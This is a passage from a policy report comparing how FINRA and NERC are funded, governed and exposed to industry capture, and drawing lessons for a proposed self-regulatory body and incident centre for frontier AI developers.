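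The biggest drawback of separating surveillance from threat sharing is that the supervisor learns less. The SEC can supervise how FINRA handles information, but the FS-ISAC is not an SRO, so the SEC cannot use those powers to check whether the FS-ISAC softened a warning to protect a large member. Regulation SCI partly fills the gap by requiring exchanges and FINRA to report their own failures directly to the SEC, but it does not require this for an attack on an ordinary broker-dealer. The electricity sector reduces the problem by sending CISA a copy of each mandatory cyber report. A separate centre could do the same, though each extra copy would give its members another reason to hesitate before reporting.

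## Who pays, and who controls the budget

A utility helps pay for the E-ISAC even if it never sends in a report, because much of the centre's money comes from NERC's compulsory levy. It therefore can't punish the E-ISAC by withholding its share, whereas a broker-dealer can stop paying for the FS-ISAC by leaving. A utility can still press for a smaller budget, and such pressure would be much harder to resist in an industry with only a few companies.

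### NERC's levy

Each year, NERC's staff publish a draft budget, take comments, and consult both a budget group from the committee of industry representatives and the E-ISAC's Member Executive Committee, according to the American Public Power Association. The six Regional Entities prepare their own budgets. MRO's *Draft 2027 Business Plan and Budget Available for Review and Comment* (2026), from the Regional Entity for much of the Midwest, gives the order of approval: the regional board, then NERC's trustees, then FERC, which usually rules in October or November.

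On October 30, 2025, FERC accepted all seven budgets for 2026, according to WECC, the Regional Entity for the western grid. Those budgets and that of a small western advisory body were together 5.2 percent larger than in 2025, and the levies rose 6.9 percent. FERC sometimes wants more explanation. In July 2023, with half the year already over, it accepted NERC's clarification of several parts of that year's budget (Mann, 2023, *FERC Accepts NERC Budget Update*).

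NERC divides its levy among the utilities that supply customers, in proportion to the electricity used in their areas. The 2026 levy is roughly $114 million, so a utility with 2 percent of the total use would owe about $2.3 million, which it would recover through its customers' bills. Americans and Canadians use very roughly 4.5 billion megawatt-hours a year, so a household that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year contributes about 25 cents to NERC, plus something for its Regional Entity.

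Each customer pays too little to have much reason to follow NERC's budget, so utilities follow it for them. In July 2026, the American Public Power Association, Large Public Power Council, and Transmission Access Policy Study Group objected that the levy would nearly double between 2022 and 2029, from $78 million to $153 million. They mainly asked NERC to keep the yearly increase slightly below the planned 10.3 percent by rebuilding its reserves more slowly. Three increases of 9.9 percent would still bring the 2029 levy to about $151 million, a saving of less than $2 million. The groups also asked NERC to say what improvement it expected from each major investment.

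The three groups also wanted to know how data centres would affect the levy. If NERC needs a fixed sum, extra demand spreads that sum over more electricity but shifts some of the cost to utilities whose areas are growing fastest. Data-centre owners already help pay for NERC through their electricity bills, whether or not NERC has registered them.

Reserves cover surprises between budgets, but they are fairly small. WECC's *2027 Draft Budget Overview* describes a policy of holding one to three months of operating expenses, with a ceiling of $10.5 million. MRO planned to use $1.6 million of its reserves to limit its 2027 levy to $26.7 million, an increase of 1.9 percent.

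### FINRA's fees

FINRA expects to collect $1,623 million in 2026. The figures below come from FINRA's budget summary.

| Source of income, 2026 | $ million | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Regulatory fees | 1,089.2 | 67% |
| User fees, such as those for registration, qualification exams and arbitration | 420.3 | 26% |
| Payments for work done under contract, mostly for stock exchanges | 113.9 | 7% |
| Total | 1,623.4 | 100% |

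Most of FINRA's regulatory fees come from three charges. The Gross Income Assessment is a yearly charge on a firm's revenue from the previous year, at rates that vary by tier. The Trading Activity Fee is collected monthly on trades in covered securities. The Personnel Assessment depends on how many registered representatives a firm had at the end of the previous year, and firms with more representatives pay a lower rate for the additional ones.

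FINRA's operating budget was about $1.3 billion in 2024 and nearly $1.4 billion in 2025. It fell to $1.224 billion in 2026, after FINRA merged departments and paid some staff to leave. Technology projects and one-time costs bring planned spending for 2026 to $1.458 billion, which would leave $165 million to add to reserves.

FINRA's board, which has a large minority of industry governors, approves its budget. The SEC's formal say comes through its review of fee changes. It can object to a fee, but FINRA can start charging it before the review ends. FERC, by contrast, rules on NERC's whole budget before the year begins. The SEC has no comparable yearly occasion to ask whether FINRA spends too little on examining large firms.

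FINRA's fee income also moves with the market, which makes it hard to predict. FINRA (2024) warned its members that necessary spending would outpace revenue in the coming years, and its board unanimously approved a plan to raise fees. Its 2025 budget assumed that it would have to draw $54 million from reserves, but trading and industry revenue were so strong that income exceeded the budget by about $155 million, even after rebates. FINRA returned $50 million of its 2024 fees and then $100 million of its 2025 fees. *FINRA returns US$100 million to members, 17 months after announcing fee hike* (Barnes, 2026) drew attention to the awkward timing.

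FINRA has covered budget shortfalls with reserves that originally came from the sale of Nasdaq, the stock exchange it once owned. In 2018 it expected to spend $978 million and take in $842 million, and it covered the gap of about $136 million from reserves instead of raising fees, according to Markets Media's *FINRA Issues 2018 Budget Summary* (2018). FINRA's board now aims to hold reserves equal to at least a year's spending, far more than WECC's policy allows. With reserves that large, FINRA could keep its investigators at work through a bad year in the markets. A new AI body would start without such reserves unless its founders or Congress provided them.

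### What happens to the fines

A regulator that keeps the fines it imposes has a financial reason to impose more. Small firms suspect that FINRA brings cases to keep its numbers up, and their suspicion is partly about money. FINRA first published a budget summary and its principles for spending fines in January 2018, after members and others asked for more openness about both.

Under these principles, FINRA accounts for fines separately, and its board or finance committee must approve any use of them. The money may go only to four purposes:

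- one-time projects that improve FINRA's oversight or help firms comply
- education for investors and firms, and training for FINRA's staff
- projects that new legal, regulatory or audit requirements make necessary
- reserves, if they fall too low

In 2025 FINRA spent $84.9 million on projects eligible for funding from fines. That year's fines covered $74.2 million, and reserves and surplus income covered the rest. FINRA reports that the projects included $10.4 million for examiners' software and $8.8 million for staff training.

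FINRA tells its critics that it budgets for no income from fines and ignores fines when it decides pay. These rules remove the most obvious temptations to impose fines for income. But spending that fines could fund exceeded the fines by $10.7 million in 2025, so each extra dollar of fines up to that amount would have saved FINRA a dollar of its other money. The incentive is weak, since fines equalled less than 5 percent of FINRA's operating revenue, and its enforcement record doesn't suggest that it imposes fines to raise income. InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026) describes a steady fall in enforcement actions over the past decade. Paying the fines to the Treasury would remove the incentive entirely but slightly raise fees.

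In the electricity industry, WECC had large penalties available in some past years to reduce the levy in its region, so customers benefited somewhat from a utility's misconduct. FERC can make exceptions to NERC's rules on penalty money, and it approved one along with the 2026 budgets, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Accepts 2026 ERO Budgets, Approves Waiver*.

### A levy on a handful of companies

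FINRA's regulatory fees average about $340,000 per firm, or 0.03 percent of the total. Large firms pay far more, while the smallest may pay as little as the $1,200 annual minimum. A typical firm could close without visibly affecting FINRA's budget.

An AI body would be in a very different position. In the hypothetical example below, six developers share a $200 million budget in the proportions shown. The last column shows what the other five would have to pay if the largest left and the body tried to keep its budget unchanged.

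| Developer | Share | Levy, $ million | Levy after A leaves, $ million |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 35% | 70 | 0 |
| B | 30% | 60 | 92 |
| C | 15% | 30 | 46 |
| D | 10% | 20 | 31 |
| E | 6% | 12 | 18 |
| F | 4% | 8 | 12 |

A's departure removes more than a third of the budget. To make up for it, each of the others would have to pay 54 percent more, which gives B a good reason to leave too. If B left, the original charges on the remaining four would bring in only $70 million.

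A company can leave like this only while membership is voluntary. The plan that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published in July 2026 includes a voluntary phase, with participation later becoming a condition of releasing a model in the United States. During that phase, A's executives wouldn't need to threaten anyone, because they would know that the staff already understood what a harsh finding about A might cost them.

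Compulsory membership would stop A from leaving, but A could still challenge its bill in court or lobby the supervisor for a smaller budget. Having a dozen members instead of six would help only if they were similar in size. The body could also cap any one company's share at, say, 20 percent. In the illustration, A and B would then pay $40 million each, and the four smaller companies would pay the other $120 million between them, up from $70 million. A cap low enough to limit the largest companies' influence could therefore seriously burden newcomers.

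With so few members, it would also be safer to send fines to the Treasury. Suppose the body followed a simple version of the electricity practice, fining A $100 million and using the money to reduce everyone's levy in proportion. A would get $35 million back, and its competitors would share the other $65 million. Because they would profit from A's punishment, any evidence or advice they gave in the case would be suspect. FINRA's rules wouldn't work much better, because a single fine could exceed everything the body spent on qualifying projects in a year.

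### Where an AI body's money could come from

The simplest proposal is to charge the developers. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) calls for an industry-funded Frontier AI Regulatory Organization (FARO) that could pay market-rate salaries, but its chapter on FARO gives no formula for the fees. Hassabis also wants the industry to pay. Industry funding is close to FINRA's system and has the same weakness as the hypothetical levy above.

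*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas 2026) proposes collecting a levy from the companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers, much as utilities pass on NERC's levy. The self-regulatory body would set its own budget, subject to the supervisor's approval and to a minimum and maximum that Congress would fix as percentages of spending on computing. The levy would also cover foreign models and models with published weights whenever they ran on American infrastructure, even if their developers were not members.

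Suppose that the charge applied to $100 billion of computing a year and that Congress set a floor of 0.1 percent and a ceiling of 0.3 percent. The budget would have to be between $100 million and $300 million. The floor would stop hostile board members, or a supervisor under political pressure, from severely underfunding the body. It would give less protection in a slump, because the guaranteed minimum would fall to $50 million if spending on computing fell by half.

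Thomas argues that this levy would dilute the influence of any single developer. It probably would, but by less than it first appears, because several of the companies sending the largest payments would still have a stake in the body's decisions. Google sells computing power and also builds frontier models, while Microsoft and Amazon sell it and have large investments in OpenAI and Anthropic respectively. Congress would also have to decide how to charge developers that run their models in their own data centres. They buy little computing power from others, so they could avoid most of a levy that covered only sales.

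In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) object to any arrangement in which companies pay for their own evaluation. They compare it with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that created a mortgage security paid an agency to rate it, and could switch to another agency that seemed likely to be more lenient. The agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later lost most of their value.

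The comparison with rating agencies fits some parts of the proposals better than others. A developer subject to a compulsory levy can't choose another regulator, so the body doesn't have to compete for its business. During a voluntary phase, a developer could at least withdraw its funding. The closest match is an interim measure in Google's paper, under which developers would hire independent auditors to check each year whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. An auditor who wanted the contract renewed would be in much the same position as a rating agency. The body could reduce this problem by assigning the auditors itself and paying them from the levy.

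Nguyen and colleagues would divide the work according to who pays for it. Only "neutral, non-industry money" could fund the specifications that define what counts as safe or properly tested. Developers would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that produces AI benchmarks. Institutions with a public-interest record, such as the research organization RAND, would carry out the evaluations. They don't discuss incident response separately, but the definition of a reportable incident would presumably belong with the specifications, outside the developers' control.

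They leave open who would supply the neutral money. If money from AI companies may not influence the specifications, a levy on the industry is ruled out, and perhaps so are donations from people who made their fortunes in AI. Congress is the most obvious remaining source, but Thomas considers its yearly appropriations unstable. A one-time endowment would be steadier. Thirty specialists at $1 million each would cost $30 million a year, which a $750 million endowment could support by spending 4 percent annually. That is a lot to ask of Congress before the body has done anything, though it would fund only the work where independence matters most.

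### The first years

None of these sources would be secure at first. The compute levy needs a statute, but Thomas suggests that developers could start under a voluntary agreement before Congress acts. Until then, nobody could force a cloud company to pay, so the money would probably have to come from the developers.

Nguyen and colleagues partly address this by proposing a single agreement that covers several years of funding and access to a company's models, including those it uses only internally. The company could then not quietly cut off one while continuing the other. But an open break would do more damage, because the body would lose the money and the access at once. Collecting two years' fees in advance would reduce the immediate financial loss. In the hypothetical case, the body would hold A's next $140 million and have time to find other funds or ask Congress for help. A might still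 leave, but it would have less reason to expect the threat to change a finding.

### What the money has to buy

The largest cost would probably be people. Thomas uses about $1 million a year as a benchmark for a good AI engineer's pay. FINRA's 2026 operating expenses, including technology and offices, come to about $321,000 per budgeted post. NERC's entire 2026 levy would pay for about 114 engineers at the $1 million benchmark, leaving nothing for other costs.

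A body with $200 million could employ 100 engineers at that rate and have half its budget left. If it lost developer A's $70 million, it would have to cut most of its other spending or dismiss many of the engineers it had just recruited, who could easily find work at the companies they had been examining. The loss would be especially damaging to an incident centre, which needs experienced staff on call even in months without incidents.

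High salaries are hard to fund with government money. Thomas concedes that Congress could let an agency charge the industry and pay outside the normal federal scale, but says it doesn't in practice write laws that let civil servants earn $1 million. Either a developer fee or a compute levy could support such salaries at a private body. The levy has a small advantage because its income would tend to grow with the industry, and so probably with the salaries that developers offer.

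Developers could contribute people and computing power instead of cash. Thomas wants member companies to lend experts to the committees that draft rules, and free computing time could make testing much cheaper. This help would be useful, but the budget should record its value. If a developer gave a body $10 million in cash and lent it engineers and computing time worth $60 million, the body would depend on that developer as heavily as the hypothetical body depends on A, but its published accounts might show only the $10 million.

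## How industry captures such bodies, and what the record shows

A company can steer an SRO without providing much of its funding. It can vote on rules, lend the engineers who draft them, help choose the board, or supply data. None of this is improper in itself, so capture is hard to prove.

### What counts as capture

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. Companies want subsidies, barriers against new competitors, restraints on rival products, and help keeping prices up. They often succeed because a rule that costs ten million customers a dollar each can bring $10 million to a handful of companies, which gives those companies much more reason to study the rule than any customer has.

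Stigler tested his theory of regulatory capture on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States with many farm trucks tended to allow heavier loads, while states where trucks competed with railways for short hauls tended to allow lighter ones.

Almost every rule benefits some company, however, so a benefit alone proves little. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a higher bar in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). On their account, someone who alleges capture has to show three things:

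1. what the public interest required, stated clearly enough for others to dispute it
2. that the rule, or its enforcement, moved away from that and towards what the industry wanted
3. that the industry tried to bring this about, by means that could plausibly have worked

A regulator that is merely slow or mistaken may meet the first two conditions, but only a captured one meets the third. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation at all, which may be a reason to abolish the regulator. Under weak capture, regulation still does more good than harm but less than it should, which is a reason to repair the regulator.

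| Route | What companies do | Where an outsider could look |
|---|---|---|
| Votes on rules | Reject drafts until they are weak enough | Ballot records and successive drafts |
| Board seats | Elect or promote sympathetic members | Members' careers, investments and votes |
| Control of information | Supply the data, models and experts | Findings that the SRO could not reproduce alone |
| Weak enforcement | Persuade staff to drop or shrink cases | Different penalties for similar violations |
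| Shutting out newcomers | Support rules that cost rivals more | Refused applications, and compliance costs by size of firm |

Companies can also influence a regulator before it exists. Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, objects that Google's proposal reserves a special regulator for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but would leave most other harms, such as those from automated hiring and dismissal, to existing law. That division may be sensible, but Google helped to draw it and has products on both sides. An incident centre built on the same division would receive no reports of the harms left to existing law.

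### Dealers who avoided odd eighths

The clearest case of capture in an SRO is the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor. In the early 1990s it owned the Nasdaq stock market and also regulated the dealers who traded on it. Dealers offered to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and they earned the difference, called the spread. They quoted most prices in eighths of a dollar, or 12.5 cents.

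*Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), by William Christie and Paul Schultz, compared 1991 quotes for 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks with quotes for 100 stocks of similar price and size on the New York and American exchanges. Quotes on the two exchanges used the full range of eighths, but for 70 of the 100 Nasdaq stocks, dealers almost never quoted an odd eighth, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜.

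If dealers don't quote prices in odd eighths of a dollar, the spread cannot be smaller than 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and later sold them lost at least $250 to the spread, while competition might have cut the loss to $125. Christie and Schultz could not explain the pattern by trading volume or the other usual influences on spreads, and raised the possibility that the dealers were tacitly colluding.

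Newspapers reported the findings on May 26 and 27, 1994. Dealers in Microsoft, Cisco and Amgen began using odd eighths almost at once, and spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. Some economists argued that dealers could have settled on round numbers without any agreement. That could explain why dealers had avoided odd eighths, but it less easily explains why so many began using them at the same time.

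In August 1996 the SEC reported that dealers had followed a pricing convention and pressured those who broke it. According to the SEC, the NASD had seen signs of the problem by 1990 and had failed to deal with it. The SEC also found that the NASD had applied its membership criteria inconsistently, and had vigorously pursued violations by a group of newer firms while neglecting violations by the dealers. The dealers resented these firms, which used the NASD's automated system for small orders to trade at prices that dealers had been slow to update.

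The NASD case meets all three of Carpenter and Moss's conditions. Investors had an obvious interest in competitive prices, the NASD's enforcement favoured the dealers, and the SEC documented how the dealers had used their influence.

The NASD settled without admitting or denying the findings. It agreed to spend an extra $100 million on surveillance and enforcement over five years and to fill at least half of its board with people from outside the industry. It had already begun to separate its regulatory arm from the market, as a committee led by former senator Warren Rudman had recommended. Starting in January 1997, new SEC rules required dealers to display customers' orders that beat their own prices, and spreads fell sharply. The dealers also paid about $1 billion to settle a lawsuit by investors.

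Two academics exposed the convention using records of quotes, although the NASD and the SEC had years to find it. Outsiders could not do the same for an incident centre that kept all its reports confidential. The reforms also changed how the market worked, so the narrower spreads are not evidence that a better board would have been enough.

### Failures that may not be capture

Bernard Madoff's fraud collapsed in December 2008 and Allen Stanford's in February 2009. FINRA's board appointed a special committee, led by a former head of Congress's audit agency, to find out why FINRA's examiners had missed both frauds, and the committee reported later in 2009.

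Stanford sold certificates of deposit from a bank he owned in Antigua, partly through an American broker-dealer that FINRA regulated. Investors lost billions of dollars. The committee found that FINRA's predecessor had received warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. Staff did not pursue the warnings properly, partly because they doubted that the certificates were securities within their jurisdiction. FINRA did not regulate the investment advisory business through which Madoff ran his fraud, but it regularly examined the broker-dealer in the same firm. The committee thought the examiners had come across facts they should have questioned further. It recommended better training, a unit dedicated to fraud, and wider jurisdiction.

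Madoff had chaired Nasdaq and held posts at the NASD, which gives reason to suspect capture. But Carpenter and Moss's third condition requires evidence that the industry interfered, and the committee instead blamed confusion over jurisdiction and poor handling of tips. FINRA's own board commissioned that review, so its findings should be treated with some caution. However, the SEC's inspector general found similar failures at the SEC, which had received repeated complaints about Madoff, and found no evidence that improper connections had influenced its staff. Since a government agency made much the same mistakes, self-regulation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

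*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, uses FINRA's public database to follow about 1.2 million advisers registered between 2005 and 2015. About 7 percent had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms the share was over 15 percent. Past offenders were about five times as likely to offend as the average adviser. Roughly half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44 percent of those who did found work at another firm in the industry within a year.

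These results are consistent with lenient enforcement, because FINRA let many repeat offenders keep their registration. But the paper is about hiring, and some firms apparently chose to employ people whom others had dismissed. FINRA later adopted its rule on firms with long disciplinary records to address part of this problem. FINRA also deserves some credit for its openness, since the study would have been impossible without its public database. Nobody could study the cyber penalties that NERC now files in secret this way.

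### Whether NERC favours incumbents

Three law professors, Macey, Welton and Wiseman, make the most developed case against NERC in *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era*. They argue that self-regulation needs an industry with specialised knowledge, reasons for its members to police one another, and interests that match the public's. The electricity industry met these conditions fairly well when regulated monopolies ran most of the system, because a failure at one utility could black out its neighbours and utilities could recover the cost of reliability from their customers. Since the 1990s independent generators, and more recently wind, solar and battery companies, have competed with the utilities, so a reliability standard can now also determine which companies make money.

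Large utilities still have the most influence over NERC's standards. On the voting roll that Macey and colleagues examined, transmission owners, generators and companies supplying customers accounted for 347 of about 470 voters, while large and small electricity users together had eight. Weighting votes by segment reduces this imbalance. But a solar developer usually votes in only one of the ten segments, while Macey and colleagues count as many as five in which major utilities have voting power, partly through the regional bodies they influence.

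The utilities also supply much of NERC's information. NERC publishes regular assessments of whether each region will have enough electricity, and the Regional Entities provide the data, choose many of the methods, and often draft the text about their own regions. According to Macey and colleagues, NERC's finding that the Southeast had sufficient capacity came from the Regional Entity there, which consists entirely of large utilities. Reviewers from elsewhere in the industry check the submissions, and NERC's staff form their own conclusions. But the published assessments rarely identify the source of a claim, so readers usually cannot tell a utility's forecast from NERC's independent judgement.

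This part of the criticism applies strongly to incident response. When a large company has an incident, it usually has the logs, the equipment and the engineers who understand them. If an incident centre publishes the company's account under the centre's own name, the account will seem more authoritative than it is.

Macey and colleagues also argue that NERC's standards suit plants that run constantly, such as coal and nuclear plants, better than renewable sources. Carpenter and Moss's first condition is in dispute here. Macey and colleagues count rapid decarbonization as part of the public interest because many state and federal laws promote it, but NERC's statute gives it the narrower task of keeping the grid reliable, and a trustee could honestly believe that the grid needs more gas plants. They also say that NERC's standards may be slowing the energy transition inadvertently, which falls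 short of the third condition. They make a strong case that NERC's structure gives utilities the motive and the means to capture it, but a weaker case that utilities have done so, and they grant that NERC has mostly kept the power on.

### Ten years to a cold-weather standard

Cold weather is a better test, because the public clearly wants power in a freeze. In February 2011, a cold spell in Texas and the Southwest disabled power plants, and about 4.4 million customers lost electricity. FERC and NERC staff investigated and recommended that plants prepare better for winter.

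NERC began work on a standard and then ended the project. First and Faugust explain that its Reliability Issues Steering Committee, which advises the trustees, had ranked extreme weather as a low priority in July 2013. The committee considered the effects of the 2011 freeze isolated and NERC's voluntary guidelines adequate. After another severe freeze in 2014, NERC again relied on guidelines and training. By then the low ranking looked doubtful, both because of the second freeze and because, according to Macey and colleagues, severe weather caused at least eight of the ten worst grid disruptions between 2009 and 2014.

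A third freeze in 2018 led NERC to start a new project. A later report found that in 2019 one-third of the generator owners and operators surveyed still had no provisions for winter.

In February 2021 Winter Storm Uri cut power to about 10 million people in Texas. At least 246 people died, most because of the loss of electricity, and estimates of the economic damage range from $80 billion to $130 billion. The cold itself caused 53 percent of the plant failures and reductions in output. The chief executive of the Texas grid operator said the whole system had come within minutes of a high risk of collapse, which could have taken weeks to recover from.

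NERC filed its first binding cold-weather standards in June 2021, and FERC approved them in August. They required plant owners to have a plan for cold weather, inspect their equipment every year and train their staff. A second set added a requirement to protect plants against freezing. FERC approved it in 2023 but ordered changes at the same time. The draft would have let owners exempt themselves by declaring a technical, commercial or operational constraint, and it gave them five years to protect existing plants.

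Macey and colleagues say that NERC began drafting the standard only after the 2021 disaster and pressure from FERC's chairman. First and Faugust say it began after the 2018 freeze, which is somewhat more favorable to NERC because drafting would already have been under way when Texas froze. On either account, no binding standard was in force ten years after the first warning.

The delay saved plant owners money throughout that decade, but the evidence that they caused it is mixed. The self-declared exemption for commercial constraints is hard to explain except as a concession to owners. The 2013 decision could have been an honest misjudgement of a rare event, as Texas had not had a comparable freeze since 1989. FERC also shares the blame, because it could have ordered NERC to write a standard at any time after 2011 but for years only made recommendations. Industry influence probably weakened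 the rules and may have delayed them, but FERC, which had no plants to protect, tolerated the same delay.

### What NERC's defenders answer

First and Faugust largely credit the model, but they call the decision to drop the cold-weather project perhaps one of NERC's "most regrettable missteps". They base their case for NERC on its longer record.

Trees touching power lines helped cause the 2003 blackout and several before it. NERC's mandatory standards now require companies to keep trees away from lines, and no such contact has since caused a cascading blackout. The worst such contact since then, in 2007, cut off about 40,000 customers and affected only one neighbouring system. First and Faugust acknowledge that luck may have played a part. Still, this long period without such blackouts came after mandatory standards replaced voluntary ones, which had not achieved the same result.

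They also describe a much more active supervisor than a captured body would want. Between January 2007 and March 2016, FERC issued 76 orders containing 819 separate instructions about standards, and NERC had dealt with 773 of them by the end of that period. FERC usually approves an imperfect standard and orders improvements at the same time, so the fact that it has sent back only three new or modified standards outright does not show leniency.

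The two articles disagree about how much the law limits FERC. Macey and colleagues describe an unusually strict duty to defer to NERC. First and Faugust reply in effect that "due weight" to NERC's expertise creates no presumption in its favour, and that FERC has nothing to weigh unless NERC explains its reasoning. Both are FERC lawyers and may take a generous view of its powers, but the 819 instructions support their reading.

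FERC also found one route of capture and partly closed it. In a March 2010 order, it cited a project that had stalled because industry voters kept rejecting the drafts, and warned that such voting could defeat the purpose of the law. The order led to the power that lets NERC's trustees overrule a failed ballot. In a separate 2010 review of NERC's first three years, FERC complained that NERC was taking an average of 21.7 months to develop a standard, after indicating in 2007 that 12 to 15 would be enough.

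FERC's orders of March 2010 infuriated the industry. At a conference that July, representatives argued that FERC could never match the industry's knowledge, and one suggested that a discussion among chief executives would settle almost all the harder issues. Marc Spitzer, a FERC commissioner, asked whether a technical disagreement was the same as a stalemate over policy. Engineers can determine how cold a turbine can get before it fails, but their expertise doesn't give the turbine's owner any special claim to decide whether it should pay to protect it, because that dispute is about money.

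By the early 2010s the industry wanted fewer new standards, and FERC partly agreed. In 2012 FERC invited NERC to identify unnecessary requirements, and the following year it approved the removal of 34 and withdrew 41 of its own outstanding instructions. NERC's choice of guidelines over a cold-weather standard in 2013 was therefore consistent with a preference that FERC, its supervisor, had encouraged.

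### Self-regulation without a supervisor

The American chemical industry, by contrast, regulated itself through a body that had no supervisor. After a gas leak at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands in 1984, the industry's main association launched a programme called Responsible Care. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, safety and communication with the public. In its early years the programme had no outside inspectors and no explicit penalties for breaking the codes.

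In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox used federal records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The likely reason is that membership improved a company's reputation whether or not the company changed its behaviour.

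Companies chose whether to join, so differences that King and Lenox could not measure may explain part of the gap. Later work by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger also found that members' plants did worse on toxic air emissions, but that the programme reduced accidents. An explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its workers, while neighbours bear most of the harm from routine pollution. Companies may therefore need less supervision to prevent incidents that hurt them directly.

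The nuclear industry's unsupervised body, INPO, has a better reputation, which scholars often attribute to the threat that one reactor accident poses to every operator. INPO also works alongside a government regulator that can shut a reactor down. So neither case is much evidence that an unsupervised body would work when its members could profit from the risks they impose on others.

### How well the safeguards work

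NERC's main protection against industry capture is its board of independent trustees, but the industry elects them through a committee with two representatives from each of ten sectors. Macey and colleagues note that the trustees have included former chief executives of utilities and a former president of a Regional Entity, and propose giving perhaps a third of the seats to public representatives whom voters elect or officials appoint. The existing trustees are not simply the industry's delegates, since in 2024 they used their special power after the industry had repeatedly voted down a draft. But they were acting under a FERC deadline, which they did not have in 2013.

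FINRA's board has 23 votes, held by twelve public governors, ten industry governors and the chief executive. The public governors have a majority only if all twelve vote together. If one of them and the chief executive side with the industry governors, the industry's position wins by twelve votes to eleven. Nguyen and colleagues report concern about "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest that move the board away from public priorities. FINRA's independence test covers only current ties, so it would also miss a governor who hoped to join another board in the industry.

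Public comment helps when a proposed rule is public and someone outside the industry has time to read it. Studies of comments on federal rules have found that agencies tend to respond more to businesses than to other groups. Public comment also doesn't help when an SRO never opens an investigation.

Supervision can counter every route of capture, but only if the supervisor has its own information. FERC acted on this in 2016, when it ordered NERC to give FERC staff access to databases on power plant and transmission failures. Direct access would also be more useful to the supervisor of an AI incident centre than an annual summary, because the supervisor could check whether the centre had quietly classified a large developer's incidents as minor.

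Macey and colleagues also want an independent committee of federal and state officials to review NERC's performance, and suggest that Congress's audit agency could do this instead. They point to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and makes recommendations to the agencies that regulate transport. Such a reviewer has no past decisions to defend, whereas FERC took part in the cold-weather delay and would have had to criticise itself.

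### Boards for a body with a dozen members

Google proposes that the board of FARO, its planned regulator, combine independent directors with industry representatives, but doesn't specify the ratio or how members would be selected. The board would balance safety against "bold innovation and speed to market in a global race". Gondwe objects that this could turn a company's release schedule into a national interest, and that a regulator must be free to delay a model while the evidence is incomplete. He wants a public-interest majority, limits on movement between the regulator and the companies, and public summaries of audits. Under Google's plan, auditors would submit their final reports to FARO in confidence, after the company had a chance to correct the problems.

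Thomas gives a much fuller design:

- Independent governors outnumber industry governors by two or three.
- Member companies elect the industry governors, though each founding company may briefly need a seat of its own.
- A nominating committee with an independent majority proposes candidates for the independent seats.
- A candidate needs a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independent governors.
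- The supervisor can veto a successful candidate.
- Terms are staggered and longer than four years, and only the board can remove a governor.

The sitting governors could not approve the first independent members, so the law would either name those members or create a selection committee drawn from industry, government and civil society.

Requiring both independent and industry governors to approve each new independent governor should keep out obvious partisans, but it also lets the industry veto the people meant to oversee it. On a board with seven independent governors and five from industry, any three industry governors could block every candidate with a reputation for strictness. If three independent governors' terms ended in the meantime, the industry would have a five-to-four majority. The law could prevent this by keeping each independent governor in office until a successor is approved.

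The method of electing industry governors also affects which companies control the seats. If twelve companies each cast five votes for five seats, any seven of them could agree on a slate and win every seat. If each company had only one vote, any three could guarantee themselves a seat by backing the same candidate. Thomas also worries that companies might vote as a bloc when one owns shares in another. Google, for example, has a stake in Anthropic, so the two may not vote fully independently.

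Independent governors would be harder to find for an AI body than in finance. Many experts on frontier models have worked for a developer, own shares in one, or rely on one for research money or computing time. Thomas thinks governors need judgement and skill at challenging powerful companies more than scientific eminence, and compares the role to that of an activist investor. This widens the pool, but governors without deep technical knowledge would depend more on staff, some of them on loan from the companies. A rule on independence would have to cover shareholdings, grants and recent employment as well as current business ties.

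Competition between developers could protect against capture, but only where their interests differ. Thomas expects companies to want their rivals examined, and a company that suspected a competitor of hiding an incident would have good reason to report it. But all of them might prefer a narrow definition of a reportable incident, late publication, and tests that a new company could hardly afford. The Nasdaq dealers competed for business every day and still kept to the same convention, though there were far more of them than there are frontier developers.

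It matters who decides which companies must join. Thomas gives that decision to the supervisor, because members would have an interest in drawing the line to suit themselves. Google would start with the amount of computation used in training and let either a federal standards institute or FARO develop a better test. If FARO wrote the test, established companies could help decide which newcomers had to pay to comply with FARO's rules.

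When a body has a dozen powerful members, an independent majority on its board is necessary but probably not sufficient. Nguyen and colleagues reach a similar view and prefer to have separate institutions evaluate models, however the board is composed. They also want evaluation to become a career with its own conflict-of-interest rules, so that evaluators do not treat the job as a step towards working for a developer. For incident response, the most useful protection might be to keep the board out of individual cases. Governors could approve the criteria for warnings in advance and review the decisions later, but no industry governor should see a draft warning about their own company or a competitor.

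### When the government takes over

An SRO can slip from the industry's control and end up serving the officials who supervise it. The Cato Institute points out that the SEC increased its control over private regulators through informal pressure as well as new legal powers. Informal pressure is hard to trace because an SRO that expects a refusal may change its plans before it files anything.

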